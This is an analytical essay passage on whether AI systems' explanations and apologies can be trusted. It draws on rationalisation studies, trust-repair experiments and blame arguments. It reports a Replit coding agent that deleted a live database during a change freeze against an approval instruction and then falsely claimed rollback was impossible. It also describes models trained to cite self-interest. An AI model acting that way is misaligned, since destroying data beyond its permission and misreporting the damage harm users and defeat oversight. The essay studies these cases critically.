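Training can also make a model's stated reasons worse. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models dilemmas such as whether an assistant should reveal a secret its user was keeping from a partner. They trained one version of each model on ordinary rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, and another on those rules rewritten to favour self-interest. Two of the researchers then sorted a sample of the models' reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

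The original LLaMA model cited safety or policy in 40% of its reasons and moral principles in another 40%. After the self-interested training, 85% of its reasons concerned things such as protecting a reputation. But when the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, included an instruction to value honesty and fairness, all the retrained model's reasons appealed to moral principles. With the opposite prompt, the original model gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time. There were only about 20 answers for each combination of training and prompt, so 85% means about 17 answers. Another model, Qwen, still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time after the self-interested training.

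Nguyen and colleagues argue that such reasons are worth recording even if the model makes them up afterwards. In their view, accountability involves judging the explanation an actor offers, and a model's explanations can show an auditor what priorities it picked up from its training. This is a good argument for an auditor, who would have reason to examine the booking agent's training if the agent constantly cited the hospital's reputation. But the patient wants to know what led to one cancellation, and a reason made up afterwards may not tell her. The hospital could also make the program's messages sound more caring, without necessarily changing how it chooses scans, by adding a line to the system prompt telling it to mention patient safety whenever it cancels one.

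### People invent reasons too

Psychologists used planted cues on people long before anyone tried them on language models. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by drawing on shared ideas about why anyone would make them. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for why Claude described carrying the 1.

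In a 2005 choice-blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch. They explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

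The experiments count against holding machines to a standard that people fail, but they don't show that the receptionist and the booking agent are equally reliable, even though both may produce a plausible story when asked. A person choosing between identical stockings has no good reason to prefer one pair, so almost any reason she gives will be wrong. A receptionist who hears about an urgent case, looks for a routine scan to move and then moves it is in a much better position to say why.

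The same caution applies to machines, because researchers also plant hints to catch them out. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same routine decisions and the same cues. Even that would be hard to do. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a choice-blindness test for 15 language models, in which a model picks one of two replies and the experimenter then congratulates it on picking the other. Because the first answer stays in the conversation, a model that objects may only have read what it wrote earlier, which people holding a photograph can't do.

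### Whether a stated reason commits the speaker

A better defence of the contrast starts from what happens after the answer. When the receptionist tells the patient that urgent cases come before routine ones, she takes a position. If she delays an urgent patient next week to fit in a friend, a colleague who overheard her can object, and she may feel the inconsistency herself. Her stated reason may guide what she does later, even if she only thought of it during the call.

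A later choice-blindness experiment supports this. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a switched photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose between the same two again. An invented reason can thus become part of what a person really prefers. This can entrench a mistake, but it also gives the patient something to rely on that a report of past causes doesn't.

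Something similar happens to language models within a single conversation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) studies a game in which a model is supposed to keep a secret choice. Once a model's choice was in the conversation, its later preferences followed that choice about 99% of the time. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model is less likely to change its answer when its earlier answer is visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model. The model being tested then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% without it, which is not a significant difference.

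So the model does more than copy the text in front of it. But a model can stick to an answer without acting on the reason it gives for it. In the secret-choice game, the models' explanations also followed whatever choice they had made, so a model may have come up with its reason only after choosing. A receptionist who defended every past cancellation but never applied her reasons to the next one wouldn't be committed to them in any useful sense.

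The larger difference is that, once the conversation ends, the booking agent answers the next patient with no record of what it told the first, unless somebody has built a shared memory. The hospital may also be running fifty copies at once. If copy 12 promises that urgent cases will always come first, the other 49 have no record of the promise. They may all follow the same rule because they come from the same training, but they would do so whether or not copy 12 had made the promise.

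The developer can change this by storing each promise in a record that every copy must read before it cancels a scan. The machine's answer would then shape later conduct, perhaps more dependably than a receptionist's memory does. But this would last only as long as the people in charge left the system alone. A new system prompt could reverse the program's priorities, as happened to LLaMA, and an update could replace the model. The hospital would have to commit to keeping the record and making later versions follow it, which would make the commitment the hospital's even though the program stated it.

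The commitment reply therefore preserves a contrast with today's systems, but later systems might not differ in the same way. It doesn't support the view that no machine could ever be committed to a reason. A successor that remembered its answers, recognised them as its own and applied them to new patients would have much of what makes the receptionist's reason worth relying on.

### What would make an answer trustworthy

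The easiest way to check a machine's answer is to compare it with the log. If the program cancelled the scan at 9:12 and the urgent case came in at 9:40, the urgent case can't be the reason. A log that fits the answer is weaker evidence, because a case that arrived at 8:50 might still not have affected the decision.

It helps if the program has to write down its reason before it acts. In the secret-choice game, when the researchers established both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models later reported that reason, but when the researchers established only the choice, the models produced an explanation to fit it. A reason recorded at 9:11 can't have been made up in response to the patient's text. But the experiments with hints show that a draft written before the decision can also leave out what caused it, so the hospital needs to test the reason as well as store it.

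The hospital can do this by replaying the decision without the urgent case. If the program still cancels the scan, the urgent case wasn't needed for the result. The hospital could also replace the patient's name with another and see whether the result changes. A model can run this kind of test on itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models could send a scenario to a copy of themselves with details of race and gender removed, and they overwhelmingly deferred to the copy's decision. A booking agent that did this could tell a patient what it would have decided without knowing her sex, instead of assuring her that her sex made no difference. The test can fail because other details, such as a first name, may reveal what the program was supposed to ignore.

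Internal measurements can catch errors that a replay can't. Replaying the sum of 36 and 59 with other numbers might never have revealed that Claude didn't carry the 1, because carrying gives the same answers as the method Claude used. But the measurements still need interpreting. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her all the calculations, but she still can't tell whether her low income or her late card payments counted against her. Somebody has to translate the activations into considerations she can recognise, and for now this is slow even for simple prompts.

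It is easier to question the program repeatedly. The hospital can ask about the same cancellation in several wordings and in separate conversations, and include questions that suggest a different reason. If the program gives an urgent case as the reason in one conversation and a missed reminder in the next, at least one of the accounts is wrong or incomplete. Consistent answers prove less than inconsistent ones, because a model that has learned the school method from thousands of textbooks may describe it every time it is asked and be wrong every time.

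The patient can't run any of these checks from her phone, so the hospital would have to run them before it let the program send explanations of its decisions. It could then have the program send testable claims. "An urgent case came in at 8:50, and without it you would have kept your slot" is a better message than "An urgent case needed it", because the hospital can look up the time and replay the morning without that case to check the rest.

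## What machines' answers do for the people who ask

Suppose the hospital has run its checks, and the patient gets a true message saying that an urgent case came in at 8:50 and that she would otherwise have kept her slot. Tigard would expect this message to do her some good. People who distrust machine answers worry that she might have been just as content with a false one, and that once the program has replied, the hospital's staff may feel no need to reply themselves.

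Most of the evidence on the first worry comes from experiments in which a robot fails people and then says something about the failure, and the people rate how much they trust it. Trust is an imperfect measure of what the patient gains, because more trust in the booking agent is good for the patient only if the agent deserves it. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who trust a system too little won't use it, and people who trust it too much may rely on it at their own risk.

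### An error or a choice

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had 44 students carry out computer-simulated military missions. The students scouted for enemy troops in an area with hidden explosives, following a partner whose job was to detect the explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both, but the students with the robot believed it was acting by itself.

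The partner first led the student safely past an explosive. Its next instruction led to an explosion a few metres ahead, which was harmless but meant to startle. Shortly afterwards the partner explained itself. In one mission it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

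The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles). These were the average ratings:

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
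| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Students who heard about the weak sensor again thought that the partner meant well. When students heard that it had chosen speed over their safety, their average rating of its benevolence fell even lower than it had after the explosion. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the robot and the human, though with 22 students in each group they could easily have missed a modest one.

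Every student heard an explanation in both missions, so some of the recovery may have come with time. The difference between the two explanations' effects is more informative than either recovery. It suggests that patients would think better of a booking agent that blamed a mistake in the file than of one that said an urgent case came first. A hospital that chose its messages to raise satisfaction scores would therefore tend to blame faulty data, whether or not the data had been faulty.

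The experiment also shows that such an explanation can restore trust without being true. The students' trust recovered even though there was no sensor and the researchers had arranged the explosion and written both explanations. The students had no way to test what they heard. They also couldn't ask about it, because they could hear their partner but not reply, whereas the patient can text back.

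### Justifying a disputed decision

A robot that works among people will sometimes have to break one norm to keep another, and some people will think it chose wrongly. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on such cases, with 3,596 participants in total. The experiments compared mere explanations, which give the reason the robot acted, with justifications, which also identify the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications did more to reduce disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who disagreed with its action.

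The proposed interpretation is that people blame the robot for the particular act while crediting it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general. People seem to treat each other the same way. The psychologist Malle, in *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, reports that justifications affect trust in both humans and robots when there is moral disagreement. A patient who thinks her scan should have gone ahead may still respect a receptionist who cancelled it out of concern for someone sicker.

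This is the best experimental support for letting machines justify themselves, because the people in these studies were responding to more than hearing a view they shared. It is hard to reconcile with the students' reaction to the partner that chose speed, since that partner also gave a reason for its choice. One difference is that the students had been in danger themselves, whereas *The Power of Justifications* describes the people who disagreed with the robot as observers. A justification may work better on onlookers than on the person who bore the consequences of the decision. The patient is in the students' position, so if this is right, "An urgent case needed it" may impress her less than it would her neighbour.

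It is also unclear whether the robot deserves the credit. Some philosophers argue that a justification requires only considerations that actually favour the act, so people can trust a justifiable system even if nobody can explain how it works. The patient can judge for herself whether urgent cases should come before routine ones. But the participants seem to have also inferred from the robot's justification that it was competent, which is safe only if the robot weighed the norms it mentioned. A booking agent that cancels by a learned rule and then finds an urgent case to cite is just as likely to cancel on a day when there is no urgent case.

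### How much trust comes back

The effects look less impressive across many studies. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared attempts to repair trust in a robot with no attempt. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was so small that Esterwood doesn't consider it practically meaningful.

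Repeated mistakes make trust harder to restore. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes an earlier study that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and reports that none fully restored people's trust after a robot had made three mistakes. The researchers regretted this because a robot that loses people's trust gets no chance to learn from its mistakes, and people lose any benefits it could have brought them.

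An apology can't restore the patient's trust if the program keeps cancelling her scans, and this is partly good for her. If it could, the hospital could go on cancelling them and apologising. By the third cancellation she has good evidence that the apologies don't predict what the program will do, and she is right to give them less weight. The program also doesn't need her trust to improve, because the company that sold it can retrain it without her.

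An explanation may still shorten a period of distrust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust in a robot rose steadily until the robot broke it, then fell and gradually rose again. Among people who heard an explanation, trust did not change significantly after the violation, although its average level was lower. The experiment ended too soon to show whether the people without an explanation would have caught up after more successful cooperation. If they would have, the explanation saved some time, but the robot's good conduct was enough to restore trust without it.

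Averages also hide differences between people. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to a robot's apologies. It recommends that robots assess how trusting a person is so that they can keep working with her effectively. A hospital could misuse that advice by giving trusting patients less for the same loss. It could send only a warm apology to the patients whom an apology would satisfy, and keep the telephone calls and early replacement slots for those who would otherwise complain.

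The same study found that denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation. That gives a company some reason not to have its program deny everything, but it doesn't give the program a reason to admit only what is true.

### What an apology contains

Harland and colleagues reviewed research on machine apologies from 2020 to 2023. They distinguish three things an apology can do for the person who receives it: comfort her and restore her dignity, show that the offender accepts the standard he broke, and give her information about what went wrong and what to expect. Early experiments found that robots' apologies could restore trust, but the effects were mixed. In one, the apology made the robot likeable again but did little to restore its apparent intelligence.

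The review also lists twelve components of a good apology and illustrates them with a waiter, Taylor, who looks at his phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. He says sorry, admits he was careless, recognises the damage, and explains that he was looking at his phone. He calls this irresponsible, says how awful he feels, promises to keep the phone away, offers to replace the book and asks for forgiveness. He also listens to the customer, shows concern for her and, finally, does what he promised.

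The booking agent could write all of Taylor's sentences. If its records are good, it can truthfully explain the cancellation, recognise that the patient lost a day's work over it, and offer her a new slot. But it has no awful feeling to report, and its promise to do better is worth something only if somebody changes the rule. The patient can check whether the new slot exists and, later, whether the promise held, but she can't check the regret, which makes it the easiest part for a company to add.

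A person's apology is also evidence of moral capacity, because it shows that they can recognise a wrong and renounce it. A fluent apology from a program without that capacity is misleading evidence, even if every factual claim in it is correct.

People seem to care a lot about the practical part. In an online experiment, a robot repeatedly let its human partners down and then responded with an apology, an explanation, a denial, compensation or silence. Compensation worked best for both the partners' trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort. The Friday slot may therefore matter more to the patient than how the program words its message. The hospital has to provide that slot, so the most effective part of the program's answer depends on people.

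### Reasons that don't inform

"We cancelled your appointment because your slot became unavailable" is phrased as a reason, but it only repeats that the appointment is off. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic because any satisfaction it gives comes from its form, not its content. A busy patient might see the word "because" and not ask for more.

People don't accept every reason a machine gives them. Lebrun and Bartneck studied "phantom costs", the hidden drawbacks people suspect when someone makes them an odd offer. The offer came with a reason about eating cookies with friends, which people found implausible from a robot but not from a human. With the robot, they suspected more hidden costs, felt less trust and were less willing to accept the offer. Lebrun and Bartneck conclude that phantom costs arise when an explanation is both insufficient and implausible.

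So people do compare a stated reason with what they know about the speaker. This protects them against a robot that claims to have friends, but it doesn't protect the patient against an invented emergency, because she expects a hospital to have emergencies.

### What people wanted to know

The Edinburgh team behind the mediator chatbot asked people what answers they wanted, whereas trust experiments measure how people react to answers that researchers have written. According to Hatherall (2023), the team first held conversations and 13 interviews with people who work in health, finance and government, including clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers. It then ran four focus groups of eight people, one for each sector and one for members of the public. The Bayes Centre, which helped recruit the professionals, described a plan to discuss both low-stakes and high-stakes cases.

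The team's analysis of the focus groups, published in 2025, found that answers help in some contexts but did not establish that they always help. To judge whether a system was trustworthy, people often needed to know what it would do in future and how the values of the organisation behind it had shaped it.

This differs from the accounts of past events that the philosophers and the trust experiments mostly deal with. When the patient asks "Why did you do that?", she may partly mean "Will you do it again?", and an accurate report about the urgent case at 8:50 doesn't answer that. The booking agent could predict its own behaviour, but it can't guarantee the prediction, because the company may update the agent next month. If she asks whether the hospital cares more about full scanners than about its patients, she is asking about people, and someone who helped choose the program's goals would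 have to answer her.

The groups also showed that the public and professionals disagree about what counts as harm. This matters for any organisation that plans to offer answers only after something has gone wrong, because its staff will usually decide whether something has. A scheduler may see no harm in moving a routine scan by four days, while the patient has lost a day's pay and spent a weekend worrying. If the program classifies her message as a general enquiry, she may never reach anyone who can answer her.

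There was also confusion about what British regulators expected of organisations that use such systems. A sample of thirty-two people is too small to show how common any of these views are. But the groups help identify questions that an experimenter might not think to ask, such as the one about the future.

### Whether explanations move the blame

The second worry is that a machine's answers let people off the hook. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, develop it into an argument about systems that explain their decisions afterwards. They call everyone who is subject to such a decision a "patient", whether or not a hospital is involved. Their argument is roughly this:

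1. When people blame someone, they respond to the reasons for which she seems to have acted.
2. A system that explains its decision appears to have acted for reasons.
3. People will therefore be readier to blame the system.
4. Explanations also make the person affected seem to understand the system and to have some control over it.
5. People will therefore be readier to hold her responsible too.
6. Developers decide what the explanations contain, so they can encourage both mistakes.
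7. Explanations can therefore hide the responsibility that they were supposed to reveal.

The steps about the person affected are more original. "If you had confirmed by Monday evening, you would have kept your appointment" is useful to the patient, but it makes the cancellation sound like her own doing. If nobody had told her that the program cancels unconfirmed scans, she had no more control on Monday than if it had picked names at random. It would be fairer to say, "Our program cancels scans that patients haven't confirmed two days ahead, and we should have told you." She would still learn that she needs to confirm, and she would also learn who failed to inform her.

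Some explanations don't even give people control over the next decision. Lima and colleagues mention a loan applicant who learns that he was refused because he didn't have enough collateral. He may feel that he understands the refusal, but he still has no house to offer as collateral.

They present this as an argument, and the evidence they cite is mostly indirect. People blame AI systems for harm, and in one study they blamed systems that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. But they blamed the systems whether or not the systems could explain their decisions. To show that explanations increase blame, a researcher would have to vary the explanation and keep the harm the same.

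Other findings support the first half of the argument. Malle reports that people explain robots' behaviour by citing reasons, as they do for humans, and that about 70% of people consider robots and AI viable targets of blame. Most people are evidently willing to go from attributing reasons to a machine to blaming it.

The justification experiments complicate the next step, because people disapproved less of a robot that justified itself. This fits Lima and colleagues' view that good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it. But if so, people don't see a machine as more blameworthy merely because it explains itself. A developer who wanted a scapegoat would need the machine to give a bad reason, and most developers will want their products to give good ones.

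A good justification may make people less angry with the program, but it is unclear how it would affect their anger with the hospital. They might forgive everyone, or they might look past the program to the people who set it up. People can fully blame both a program and its owner, so blaming one less needn't mean blaming the other more. The experiments on trust mostly concern opinions of the robot. The direct test would be to describe one harmful cancellation with and without the program's explanation, and to ask how much people blame the program, the company, the hospital and the patient. Without such results, it is reasonable to suspect that mach­ine answers shield people from blame, but nobody has established that they do.

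Lima and colleagues' remedies make sense even if the suspicion turns out to be exaggerated. Developers should ask whether a system needs to give explanations at all, prefer systems that people can understand from the outset over ones that add an explanation afterwards, and test explanations on the people who will receive them. The explanations shouldn't emphasise the algorithm's agency, so a message that begins "The hospital's booking rules" would be better than one that begins "I decided". Lima and colleagues also want binding regulation, because they doubt that companies will take on the responsibility voluntarily.

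### The agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, a coding agent gave an account of its actions that thousands of people read. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes to the system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

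Lemkin demanded an explanation from the agent. It replied that it had run commands without permission, had panicked when its queries came back empty, and had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had destroyed months of work. The agent also admitted violating Lemkin's trust, according to Tom's Hardware. As text, the reply has much of what Harland and colleagues look for in an apology, including responsibility, explanation and moral admission.

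Some of it was true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The claim about panic is more doubtful. Empty results may well have set off the commands, but "I panicked" is how a person would describe that, and nothing in the public reports shows that the program was in a state that could properly be called panic. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post, quotes an account in the magazine Fast Company that says Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. That is hard to reconcile with "months of work", although the records may have taken longer to collect.

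The agent's most important claim was false. It told Lemkin that it couldn't roll the database back to an earlier saved version because it had destroyed all the versions. Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described the rollback feature as covering database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while Fast Company credits Replit.

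The agent's apologetic tone may have made this falsehood easier to believe. People usually suspect a wrongdoer of playing down the damage, so someone who says he has ruined everything sounds honest. But a program that has learned to sound sorry can exaggerate its guilt as easily as hide it. In this case the exaggeration was the harmful part, because a person who believes his data is gone for good has no reason to try to recover it.

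People made the repairs. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. The company was also improving its rollback system and working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. NDTV quotes his promise to refund Lemkin and to hold a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. The agent had already given a detailed confession, so the promise of a postmortem shows that Replit didn't regard the confession as settling the matter.

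So the agent's answer did not let the humans avoid answering. Masad replied publicly within two days of Lemkin's posts, and the agent's dramatic confession probably helped attract the attention that made a reply necessary. But Lemkin runs a well-known community for software founders, and his posts spread widely. A patient who gets one bad text message from a booking agent has no such audience, and the hospital could easily ignore her.

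People can also easily confuse the speakers in this case, because the company and its agent are both usually called "Replit". Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him that no rollback was possible, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Replit had admitted a catastrophic error, but no employee had said either thing. A customer who hears a firm statement under a company's name will reasonably assume that the company stands behind it, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot.

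Lemkin drew the right lesson when he told Fortune that if he had better understood how such systems behave, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database and found that it was wrong.

### Whether it helps to sound like a machine

Tigard conceded that machines built to answer could deceive people and leave them more cut off from the world. Part of his solution was to keep the machines' responses noticeably different from human ones. Some evidence supports this. The robot that spoke of eating cookies with friends lost people's trust by giving a human reason, so a company gains nothing from such imitation. Malle also reports that about 20% of people decline to judge robots' moral trustworthiness, and that more people decline when the robot looks simpler. A booking agent with a plain style and no first name might therefore lead fewer patients to believe it has a conscience.

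However, a distinctive style does little against false statements. The students rated the human soldier as more human-like than the robot, but explanations from either partner affected their trust in much the same way. Lemkin called Replit a tool, with flaws like every tool, but he still seems to have believed what it told him about the rollback. People also believe maps and petrol gauges without mistaking them for people. A mechanical voice may even make a false claim more convincing if the listener expects machines to be accurate about themselves.

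Besides knowing that a machine wrote her message, the patient needs to know which of its claims somebody has checked and who will put things right if they are false. The booking agent could label the time of the urgent case as an entry from the hospital's calendar, and its account of why it chose her scan as its own unverified report. It could leave out the regret and give the name and number of the manager in charge of bookings. A rule requiring Lemkin's agent to send him to the page about rollbacks before declaring his data lost would have helped him more than any change in its tone.
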